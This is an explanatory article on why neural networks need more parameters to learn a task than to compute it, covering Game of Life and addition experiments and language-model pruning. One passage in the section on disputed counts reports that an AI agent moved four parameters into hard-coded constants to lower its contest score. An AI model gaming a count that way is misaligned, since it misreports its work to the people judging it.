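# Parameters that neural networks need for learning but not for the final computation

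## What does it mean to need a parameter for learning but not for the computation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function does something useful, such as recognizing a face or continuing a sentence. A network usually has to be much larger to learn a task than to perform it. After training, engineers can often delete a large share of the weights, or copy the network's behavior into a smaller network, and lose little performance. Yet the small network commonly fails when they train it from scratch. Surplus parameters are those the larger network has beyond what it needs to represent the function it ends up computing.

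### A network with two neurons

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies the neurons' outputs by further weights and adds up the products. This sum is either the network's answer or an input to the next layer.

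Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x)

Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged. This takes two neurons, because a single ReLU is flat on one side of zero. With w₁ = 1, v₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₂ = −1, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere.

Training does not start from those values. It starts from an initialization, usually small random numbers, and relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Here the loss can be half the squared difference between output and target, added up over the examples. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased, and then takes a small step the other way:

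new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, computes the slopes from a small random batch of examples each time. Both methods use only local information, so they stop if every slope is zero, even where the loss is still high.

That can happen with two neurons. Let the training examples be x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. The weights start at w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = −0.1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.2, with η = 0.1. The neuron with weights w₁ and v₁ responds to the positive input, and its weights grow as needed. The other neuron responds to the negative input, but its output weight is positive, so it contributes +0.02 where the target is −1. Gradient descent reduces this error by shrinking the contribution. It moves w₂ from −0.1 to about −0.08 in one step and past zero within six. Neither neuron then responds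 to negative inputs. The output at x = −1 is 0 and no small change to any weight alters it, so gradient descent can't learn the second example. If v₂ had started at −0.2, gradient descent would have made v₂ and w₂ grow in size until the network returned −1 for that input.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, studied the general version, a linear function of many inputs. In their experiments with 100 inputs, two-neuron networks got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which has probability 1/2. With more neurons this becomes rarer, because every output weight has to start with the same sign. The probability is 1/8 for four neurons and 1/512 for ten. The network doesn't need the extra neurons to represent the function, but they make it less likely to start with weights that leave it stuck.

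The extra neurons still contribute to the output after training, though. In a four-neuron network, Tinaz and colleagues found that no single neuron settled on either of the two directions that the two-neuron solution uses. When they grouped the neurons by the sign of the output weight and summed each group, they recovered those directions exactly. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that from a sufficiently small initialization, every neuron does end up close to one of the two directions, and its starting values determine how much it contributes. The theorem assumes a good start, with at least a quarter of the neurons beginning with each sign, which a wide random network very probably has.

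Extra weights can make learning harder when they add depth to a narrow network. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so two neurons in one layer can compute it. In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained a ten-layer network, two neurons wide, on this function, and it collapsed to a constant in about 90% of runs. In such a narrow network, there is a high chance that both neurons in some layer output zero for every input. That layer then passes on no information about the input, and the gradients for the weights in earlier layers are zero. The network had far more weights than |x| requires, but each extra layer added another chance of this failure.

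### Representable and learnable

A function is representable by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if training from random weights finds such a setting. People can sometimes write suitable weights by hand, as entrants have done in a contest for the smallest network that adds two 10-digit numbers. A hand-written solution shows that the function is representable, but not that it is learnable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) places representability under approximation theory and learnability under optimization theory, and adds generalization, which concerns whether a solution holds beyond the training examples.

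Learnability depends on the architecture and the target, as representability does, but also on the training algorithm, the initialization, the data and the training time, so it makes most sense as a probability. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) define it that way in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*. They label the data with a small reference network, train many randomly initialized networks on those labels, and count the fraction whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸. The trained networks have at least as many neurons as the reference network, so a perfect solution always exists. Success rates still differed markedly between reference networks of the same size, so size alone does not determine how many extra neurons a task needs. The rates were generally highest when the reference neurons pointed in very different directions and lowest when they resembled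 one another.

A proof that a network exists does not show that gradient descent consistently reaches it, as *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) notes about its own result. The gap between what a network can represent and what gradient descent can learn is provable for parity functions, which indicate whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are set. ReLU networks whose width grows linearly with the number of bits can represent every parity function, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. This is a worst-case result for gradient descent on the full data, so most parity functions could still be easy to learn, and the result does not cover stochastic gradient descent.

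Sparse parity is the recurring example in this literature: k unknown positions out of D determine the answer, and the rest are irrelevant. Once the positions are known, a network can compute the answer with a number of neurons proportional to k, however large D is. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied how varied the neurons must be at the start of training for the slopes to contain a detectable trace of the right positions. In their idealized model of training, the required number of effectively distinct neurons grows like D^(k−1) × τ², up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the error in the measured slopes. For k = 3 and a fixed error, doubling D roughly quadruples the requirement. More precise slopes, which in practice require more data, reduce it. Extra width is therefore one way to help training find the positions, and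 Singh and colleagues show that it can be traded against others, such as more data.

Not every task needs extra parameters for learning, so the need has to be measured for each task. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) covers a family of arithmetic tasks for which theory predicts exactly what a special type of network can represent. Of 585 training runs, 510 were on tasks the network could not represent, and all of them failed. Gradient descent succeeded in 74 of the other 75 runs, and the remaining one succeeded with longer training.

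### Two yardsticks for "overparameterized"

An overparameterized network has more parameters than the task requires, and the literature uses two different yardsticks for the requirement.

One way to define overparameterization is relative to the target function. Tsikouras and colleagues call their networks overparameterized when they have more than the two neurons that a linear target needs, and Sandbrink and colleagues use the ratio of neurons in the trained network to neurons in the reference network. This definition is the relevant one for surplus parameters, but we can use it only when we know how small a sufficient network can be, which is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

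The other yardstick is the number of training examples. In the overparameterized regime of *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the parameters far outnumber the training samples. The small network in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026), for example, has 26,529 weights and trains on between 64 and 1,280 inputs, or from 414 down to about 21 weights per input. This yardstick is relevant to the question of why networks that could memorize their data still do well on new data. A well-known part of that question is double descent, in which test error peaks where the network is just large enough to fit every training example and falls again as the network grows further.

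A network can be overparameterized relative to its training data but have no more neurons than it needs to represent the target function. For example, a two-neuron network with 100 inputs has 202 weights. If it is trained on 50 examples of a linear function, it has more weights than examples, but it needs both neurons to represent the function.

Language models show how confusing the word "overparameterized" can be. Their training examples are tokens, the word fragments they learn to predict. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collects figures for 257 models and finds that the median conventional model with fewer than a billion parameters trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median is 1,040 for models with one to ten billion parameters and 210 for those with ten to a hundred billion. For larger models, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists about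 39 for Llama 3.1-405B and 15.5 for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Neighboring tokens are hardly independent examples, but if each token counts as one, none of these models is overparameterized relative to its data.

Nobody knows the smallest network that would master language, so nobody can say whether a language model has surplus parameters relative to that target function. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), advocates of ever larger models assume that present ones are still too small to master language. Even if they are, a model may still have many parameters that are surplus in the sense defined at the outset, because it could do without them and still compute the imperfect function it has learned.

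### Four things that training uses and the computation may not need

The most familiar case is the individual weight. Pruning sets selected weights to zero. A mask records the selection as a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and multiplying each weight by its entry gives the pruned network. The share of weights kept is the share of ones in the mask. Experiments on "winning tickets" use these masks. A winning ticket is a subnetwork that matches the full network when trained alone from its original early weights.

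An engineer can also remove whole neurons, layers, or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another). A network that still works after losing half its weights, scattered across all its layers, may not work after losing half its layers.

Some of what learning uses is never part of the model. The widely used optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so training stores three numbers for every one the finished model keeps. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student is then used without the teacher. These aids don't need to be pruned, but they mean that the parameter count of a small finished model can understate what it took to produce it.

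Some structures that form during training, and may have been useful then, remain in the model without serving its final computation. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, compares them to the human tailbone in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of image classifiers, many of which contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, performance improved.

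A trained model contains parts that carry out the computation and parts that only helped with training or were left over from it. Someone who confuses the two will misunderstand how the model works and wrongly predict what an edit to it will do.

Switching off part of a trained network does not always show whether the computation needs that part or only learning did. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay on Saphra's website, considers attention heads that a model relied on early in training but no longer uses for their original function. By then the heads may have become entangled with other parts of the network that generate noise and cancel it. Removing the heads would disrupt this cancellation and damage performance, even though they no longer do the job they formed to do.

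### Test, tolerance and method of removal

Researchers test whether a parameter is needed by removing it and measuring what happens, so the answer can depend on what they measure. *UniComp* (2026) reports on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B after pruning that kept about 90% of its parameters. The model retained 93–97% of its original score on tests of knowledge but only 10–21% on tests of reasoning, depending on where parameters were removed. The format of a question can also matter. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that pick the right answer from a multiple-choice list but cannot produce it when asked directly.

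Researchers also have to choose how much loss to count as none. Sandbrink and colleagues accept only a loss that is practically zero, while studies of large models usually accept a score close to the original. A close score is weaker evidence than it looks, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. If a model newly fails 50 questions and newly passes 48, its score drops by only two questions. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) finds such small net changes in compressed models despite many flipped answers.

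The method of removal is the least obvious of the three. Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. This can be done by setting the part's output to zero (zero ablation), replacing it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or substituting the value it takes on a different input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to think it is a component's neutral value. For example, if later layers depend on a component that always outputs roughly 5, zero ablation would make the component look essential, while mean ablation would make it look dispensable because its output would barely change.

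These choices matter most in the study of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behavior, and researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a standard score for faithfulness, the degree to which such an explanation matches what the network computes:

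faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 0.9, the fully ablated model 0.1 and the circuit 0.7, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. All three scores assume one ablation method, and a different method can overturn the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, but in the larger models they collapsed almost completely under zero ablation.

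Whether a part seems necessary also depends on whether it is removed alone or with others. Some attention heads are backups, which take over when another head fails. Removing only a backup changes little, so it looks unnecessary, but removing it along with the head it backs up breaks the behavior. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two procedures identify the known backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Measuring each head's effect with others already ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

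## Can a network large enough to perform a task also learn it?

A network large enough to perform a task often can't learn it, or learns it only in a few lucky runs. The clearest evidence comes from tasks so simple that someone can write down a small network that solves them. Researchers can then train networks of exactly that size from random weights and count how many reach a solution. Most of this work trains networks either to predict the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, or to add two 10-digit numbers.

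### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive (1) or dead (0). A cell with exactly three living neighbors, out of eight, is alive at the next step. A cell with exactly two keeps its current state. All other cells die or stay dead.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes this rule. Their network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every position of the grid. Write N for the number of living neighbors and c for the cell's own state. Two 3×3 filters compute

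h₁ = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(N + c − 2)

and the next state is ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁). The second filter detects that there are enough living cells, and the first detects that there are too many. A dead cell with three living neighbors gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 1. With four living neighbors, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, and the output is ReLU(2 − 10) = 0. The odd-looking 0.1 takes care of a living cell with three living neighbors, where h₂ = 2 and h₁ = 0.1, which again gives 1.

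Each of the two filters has nine weights and a constant, combining them takes two weights and a constant, and a last layer that pushes the output toward 0 or 1 has one weight and one constant, for a total of 25 trainable numbers. Predicting n steps ahead takes n copies of the filters and the combining step, followed by a single last layer, for a total of 23n + 2. A reviewer of the paper found a smaller design with an unconventional structure, so 25 is the minimum only for ordinary ReLU networks of this type.

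Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 such networks of each size from random weights, each on a million random boards. They counted a run as a success only if the network learned the rule perfectly. Three of the 64 minimal networks for one step succeeded, and none of those for two or more steps did.

Wider networks did better. More than half of the one-step networks succeeded with three times as many filters per layer, and more than half of the two-step networks succeeded with four times as many. For three, four and five steps, the success rate stayed at or below half even at 24 times the width, the most that Springer and Kenyon tried. The surplus of weights is larger than these multiples suggest, because the number of weights in a deeper network grows roughly with the square of the width. Tripling the width raises the number of weights from 25 to 85 for one step, and quadrupling it raises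 the number from 48 to 453 for two. A three-step network at 24 times the width has about 25,000 weights, although 71 would be enough to represent the answer.

The difficulty did not increase consistently with the number of steps. Among the wide networks, those for four steps did better than those for three. Springer and Kenyon could not explain this but suggested noise as a possible cause.

Springer and Kenyon also tested how fragile a lucky start was. They took the starting weights of a minimal network that had learned the rule, reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight and trained again, 128 times in all. About 20% of these runs failed, and with four to six reversed signs more than half did. The 80% success rate after one reversal is far above the 5% for a fresh random start, so many starting weights near a good set also work. The trained network was more fragile: when one of its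 signs was reversed, further training failed to repair it about 90% of the time, although the other 24 numbers were still correct.

The training data also affected how often the minimal network learned the task. In the main experiment, the share of living cells varied at random from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, the network's success rate rose to 14% with no added weights, about three times the rate at 30% and twice the rate at 40%. Their explanation is that boards with a little over a third of their cells alive produce the most living cells at the next step, and so give the network the most examples of the two- and three-neighbor cases it has to get right. On sparser boards, a network can reach a fairly low loss by predicting that every cell dies.

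### More draws or a better fit?

Springer and Kenyon connected their results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network learns because some small subnetwork in it happens to start with good weights. Extra width would then help by giving the network more chances to contain such a subnetwork. Their figures are at least compatible with this. A network of triple width has six filters, which form 15 different pairs. If each pair independently had the minimal network's 3 in 64 chance of success, at least one would succeed 51% of the time, close to the rate at triple width. Three separate minimal networks would include a success only about 13% of the time. The pairs share filters, however, so they aren't independent, and the match may be a coincidence.

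In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) thought that the choice of ReLU was to blame. As the number of living neighbors goes up, the correct output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, whereas ReLU never falls. They kept the minimal architecture and replaced ReLU with other activation functions. Some of these have parameters of their own, which training can either adjust or leave fixed.

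| Activation function | Numbers trained | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Sigmoid (S-shaped, from 0 to 1) | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh (S-shaped, from −1 to 1) | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| CELU (ReLU with a curved negative side) | 25 | 1 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (slight slope on the negative side) | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| Absolute value | 25 | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU (smooth ReLU that dips below zero) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
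| Squaring | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| PReLU (leaky ReLU with adjustable slope), slope fixed | 25 | 59% of 128 |
| PReLU, everything trained | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| PReLU, later layers left at random weights | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| Quadratic polynomial, coefficients fixed | 25 | 78% of 128 |
| Quadratic polynomial, everything trained | 34 | 128 of 128 |
| Quadratic polynomial, later layers left at random weights | 29 | 128 of 128 |

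The comparison with the earlier study is not exact, because Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, joined the edges of the board so that cells on the left border neighbor those on the right, started with half the cells alive, and stopped training as soon as a network had been perfect for two updates in a row. Their 0 of 16 for ReLU doesn't contradict the earlier 3 of 64, since a method with that success rate would fail 16 times in a row almost half the time. But the difference between 15 of 16 and 0 of 16, with the same number of weights, is far too large to be chance.

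An activation function that fits the task does not necessarily remove the surplus, because it can also reduce the size a network needs. In the game, a cell is alive at the next step exactly when u = N + c/2 lies between 2.5 and 3.5. A neuron that squares its input can compute (u − 3)², which is at most 0.25 for these cells and at least 1 for all others. One filter is then enough, and a network with 14 trainable numbers can represent the rule. ReLU needs two filters, one for the rise and one for the fall. The squaring network with 25 weights therefore has one more filter than it needs, as do the SiLU and absolute-value networks, because those functions also fall and rise. These three functions had the highest success rates of the eight without adjustable numbers. To that extent, Ahmed and Davis did not remove the surplus, because they lowered the minimum size without making the networks smaller.

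That can't be the full explanation, though. PReLU with its slope fixed at 0.25 never decreases, so it needs both filters, yet it still succeeded in 59% of runs. This is probably because it has no flat side, so its neurons can't get stuck at zero like the one in the two-neuron network above.

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) provide a cleaner case in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*. They trained minimal networks with 23 weights, not counting the final layer. With the optimizer Adam and random boards, ReLU succeeded in 24 of 100 runs and tanh in 89. Tanh never decreases, so the tanh networks had no spare filter. Yet tanh was among the functions that never worked for Ahmed and Davis. The two studies differ in the output layer, the loss and the density of the boards. Bibin and Dereventsov also tried seven learning rates and kept the best, which for tanh was 30 times the rate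 that Ahmed and Davis used. Whether an activation function works for the Game of Life depends on the rest of the training setup.

Bibin and Dereventsov also tested two steps. With 46 weights and random boards, tanh succeeded in 15% of runs and ReLU in 2%. When they replaced the random boards with a single hand-designed board, which was symmetrical and had many informative patterns, tanh rose to 68% while ReLU stayed at 2%. In another version, the network applied the same 23 weights twice, once for each step. This halved the number of weights and made learning easier, with tanh succeeding in 44% of runs on random boards and 81% on the designed one. But for three or more steps, no minimal network learned the rule under any setting they tried.

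I think more draws and a better fit are compatible explanations. A ReLU network of minimal size depends on a lucky start, and extra width makes one more likely. A suitable activation function, better data or shared weights make success less dependent on luck, but the designer has to know something about the task to choose them. Ahmed and Davis chose their functions knowing that the rule rises and falls, and Bibin and Dereventsov knew which patterns determine it. Extra width requires no such knowledge, which is a good reason to use it on tasks that nobody understands this well.

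### Adding two 10-digit numbers

The addition contest mentioned earlier grew out of an experiment in early 2026, when Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. A transformer, the attention-based architecture behind current language models, produces its output one symbol at a time, and each new symbol becomes part of the input for the next. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then set up a leaderboard, AdderBoard, and others began submitting smaller models.

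An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain an attention layer, and the program around it must be generic, so that the model, not the program, handles the carries. Each distinct parameter counts once, however many places in the network use it. Fixed codes for the digits' positions don't count toward the total, but learned ones do. The board has separate lists for models with weights worked out by hand and models trained with a generic algorithm.

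In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters that answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. The hand-coded record has since fallen further. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI research agent designed a five-parameter transformer in eight minutes for about a dollar, and that this model also got every sum right.

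The five-parameter model shows how few parameters addition requires. It works from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper. One attention head averages the two digits in the current column. Another attends to the two digits in the previous column and the answer digit the model has already produced there. Subtracting that answer digit from the sum of the two digits gives 9 or 10 when there is a carry and 0 or −1 when there isn't, so a single threshold can detect the carry. For example, if the previous digits were 7 and 8 and the answer digit was 5, the difference is 15 − 5 = 10. The model then scores the ten possible answers with a cosine that repeats every ten digits, which handles the wrap from 9 to 0.

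Gradient descent has trouble finding solutions like this. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu gives two reasons, based on a related design that replaces attention with a simpler way of combining neighboring digits. With weights set by hand, about ten parameters should be enough for 99% accuracy. But three of the weights must be close to the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, which is hard to learn, and with so few ReLU neurons, unlucky initial weights can leave some neurons stuck at zero. The network Liu managed to train had 181 parameters.

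Training now needs far fewer parameters for the same task than it once did. Several researchers had noticed that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, which looked like a limit on what training could find. Within weeks, researchers had trained models a tenth of that size. When a network of a given size fails to learn a task, the failure shows only that a particular training recipe didn't work at that size.

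Zarechnev reduced the parameter count in stages, starting from a trained model with 242 parameters. At each stage, Zarechnev looked for trained weights that had become nearly equal or nearly zero, built that regularity into the next architecture, and trained it from random weights. In a 74-parameter model, for example, one row of three attention weights had ended up close to zero, and the next model omitted it. Sharing one set of scaling weights among three places failed in a 170-parameter version but worked in a 74-parameter one. Shrinking the feedforward layer from two neurons to one failed, with only about 60% of digits correct.

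The training examples made as much difference as the architecture. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, rarely occur in random sums, so Zarechnev added extra sums of this kind early in training and phased them out later. At first the program removed them whenever accuracy on single digits passed 90%. Accuracy then dropped, the program put them back, and the cycle repeated. About one run in ten succeeded this way at 75 parameters. With a larger share of such sums and a fixed schedule for removing them, all three runs succeeded at 74. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate near 100%, since a recipe that works half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three. But if the rate had still been one in ten, the chance would have been one in a thousand. Zarechnev gives one working random seed for the 57-parameter model, so it is unclear how often training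 succeeds at that size.

Papailiopoulos describes a similar reversal on a harder task in *Can You Train a Computer?*. In 2023 his group set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it could execute programs in a simple one-instruction language. A student then tried to train one for a couple of weeks and failed. A later attempt with Claude Code succeeded, producing a transformer with 4.9 million parameters. One obstacle was that an instruction changes only 2 of the 33 positions that describe the machine's state, so a network that merely copies its input is already about 94% correct. The later attempt made errors at the changed positions count 100 times as much, so copying no longer gave a low training loss. It also used a gradual curriculum and a much smaller vocabulary.

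### Disputes over the count

Zarechnev estimated that learning addition takes 1.43 times as many parameters as representing it, comparing 57 trained parameters with hand-coded designs of 36 to 40. The ratio is 5.7 against the April record of 10 parameters and more than 11 against Ganesan's five. These ratios could still change, because nobody has proved that five is the minimum for representing addition or that 57 is the minimum for learning it.

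The counts also depend on which weights count as parameters. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, whose author hand-coded one of the entries, gives 95 parameters for a design if every nonzero weight counts and 36 if weights that only copy a value are excluded. With some redesign and looser counting rules, the total could drop to about 12. The code of *TinyAdder* includes a nine-parameter version, described in a comment as pushing the rules.

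The most serious objection is that a designer can move parameters out of the count without removing them from the computation. Ganesan's agent did this in a later session, when it cut its model from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. The agent noted that a reviewer might object to this, and under a stricter count, the total was five again. The investment firm Paradigm closes part of this loophole in its own contest by also counting frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to *About the Addition Competition*.

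Trained models benefit from the same leniency. Zarechnev's count of 57 parameters excludes four numbers that determine the position codes. The 74-parameter model had learned these numbers, and Zarechnev froze them at round values close to some of the learned ones. Training no longer has to find them, but only because an earlier, larger model did, so some of the surplus parameters were needed in the earlier research instead of in the final network.

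Parameter counts also don't measure how much information a single number can hold. The 36-parameter design stores a whole running sum in one activation, which requires 64-bit arithmetic, whereas most networks train at much lower precision. Its author doubts that training could find those weights, partly because the very large output values would make training unstable.

The gap remains despite these objections. A stricter rule would raise the trained counts as well as the hand-coded ones, and under the board's own rule the difference in April was more than sixfold. But the two lists contain different architectures, each designed for its own purpose, so comparing them can't show how often a network of a given design would learn what it can represent. The Game of Life experiments can show this, because the hand-built and trained networks differ only in their weights. The equivalent experiment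 for addition would be to train the five-parameter transformer many times from random weights and count the successes.

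## How much of a trained network can be removed, and what is lost?

In the Game of Life and addition experiments, researchers tried to train networks that were small from the start. In pruning, an engineer instead trains a large network and then deletes part of it. In recent language models, engineers can delete a quarter of the weights in the feedforward layers (the blocks of neurons between the attention layers) and lose about one point on a set of demanding benchmarks. Deleting half without retraining lowers the score by about ten points. Deleting nine tenths destroys most of what the model could do, even with retraining. The damage is also uneven, and the usual test scores do not always show it.

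### Choosing the weights

To prune a trained network, an engineer scores every weight by how much its removal would harm performance, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and trains the remaining ones further to repair the damage. If the network is still too large, the engineer repeats these steps.

The simplest way to score a weight for removal is by its absolute size, since a small weight usually adds little to the sum a neuron computes. Song Han and colleagues showed in 2015 that pruning by size compresses deep networks effectively when alternated with retraining, as Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) recount in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*.

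But the loss can be far more sensitive to one weight than to another of the same size. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla had dealt with this in 1989, in a method they called Optimal Brain Damage. Suppose one weight changes by a small amount δ while the others stay fixed. Then

change in loss ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, because otherwise gradient descent would still be moving the weight. Deleting a weight of value w means changing it by δ = −w, so

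rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × w²

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while deleting a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. Pruning by size would delete the weight of 0.1, even though this raises the loss four times as much.

The formula assumes a slope of zero, but each deletion moves the network away from the point where this is true. The method therefore needs retraining after each round, as El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) explain in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*. The formula also estimates the effect of removing each weight as if no others were removed.

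Babak Hassibi and David Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) takes account of interactions. It uses a table of curvatures, H, with an entry for every pair of weights. The cost of deleting a weight becomes

rise in loss ≈ w² ÷ (2d)

where d is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. The method also gives the best adjustment to the surviving weights. Suppose two weights, 0.3 and 0.5, multiply inputs that nearly always rise and fall together, so that each has curvature 1 and the entry for the pair is 0.9. Deleting the weight of 0.3 and leaving the other alone raises the loss by 0.045. If the engineer also raises the other weight from 0.5 to 0.77, as the method prescribes, the loss rises by less than 0.009. The deleted weight was in use, but its neighbor could supply most of what it contributed.

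### Language models without retraining

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Engineers therefore prune language models one layer at a time. They run a sample of text, called the calibration data, through the model and look for a pruned version of each layer whose outputs on that text are as close as possible to the originals. For this goal, the curvatures depend only on the layer's inputs and are easy to compute. These methods are called one-shot because they need no retraining.

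SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh published in 2023, applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon rule. It goes through a layer's weights column by column, zeroes those whose removal adds the least error, and adjusts the columns it has not yet reached. Wanda, by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the input it acts on, deletes the weights with the lowest products and leaves the rest unchanged. The Optimal Brain Damage formula gives the square of this product for the error in the layer's output, so Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage without the retraining.

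Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, compared SparseGPT and Wanda on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They removed two of every four consecutive weights in the feedforward layers, a regular pattern that current chips can exploit, and left the attention layers alone. The model's average score on tests of competition mathematics, science questions, instruction following and coding fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. When they pruned only half of the neurons, removing a quarter of the feedforward weights, the average was 70.8. The same approach lowered the average of a second model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 73.9 to 73.1.

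The calibration text also matters. *SparseDecoding* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used SparseGPT to delete half the weights in the main layers of four models, calibrating on either ordinary web text or text generated by the unpruned model. The models were then given 100 programming tasks, each to write a whole Python class from a description. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "Scattered" means that the method could delete any half of the weights, and "2 of 4" means the regular pattern.

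| Model | Unpruned | Scattered, web text | Scattered, own text | 2 of 4, web text | 2 of 4, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 22 | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 25 | 30 | 9 | 24 |

With only 100 tasks, a difference of four or five points could be chance. But every pruned model did worse than the original, and every model did better when calibrated on its own text. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a language model's earlier words become part of its input, so a small error early in an answer changes everything that follows. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the full and pruned models' internal values widened over the first dozen tokens and then leveled off.

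All the pruned models in the table keep 50% of their weights, but the pruned versions of Qwen3-32B solve from 9 to 30 tasks. The number of weights the model needs therefore depends on which weights the engineer may choose and how well the method chooses them.

### Removing more, with retraining

One-shot methods break down when engineers delete much more than half of a network's parameters. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Llama-2-7B using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The unpruned model's perplexity is 5.5.

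| Share kept | Pruning by size | Wanda | SparseGPT | Gradual pruning with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50,000 | 77 | 28 | 11 |
| 20% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 | 14 |
| 10% | 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21 |

The last column shows their own method, which deletes weights in 32 stages and trains a small fraction of the remaining weights between stages, on about 67 million tokens in total. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the average size of its slope, so the scores at each stage reflect the training since the previous one. Removing weights gradually helps. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues made the whole cut at once with Wanda and then trained all the remaining weights on the same amount of text, the perplexity with 10% of weights kept was 31, compared with 21 for the gradual method.

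A perplexity of 21 is far below 6,477, but it is still nearly four times the original. The model's average score on seven multiple-choice and similar tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 49.2% with 30% of the weights kept, and to 38.8% with 10% kept. Models ruined by pruning by size still scored about 33%, presumably by guessing. The model that kept 10% of its weights retained only about a fifth of its original advantage over that score.

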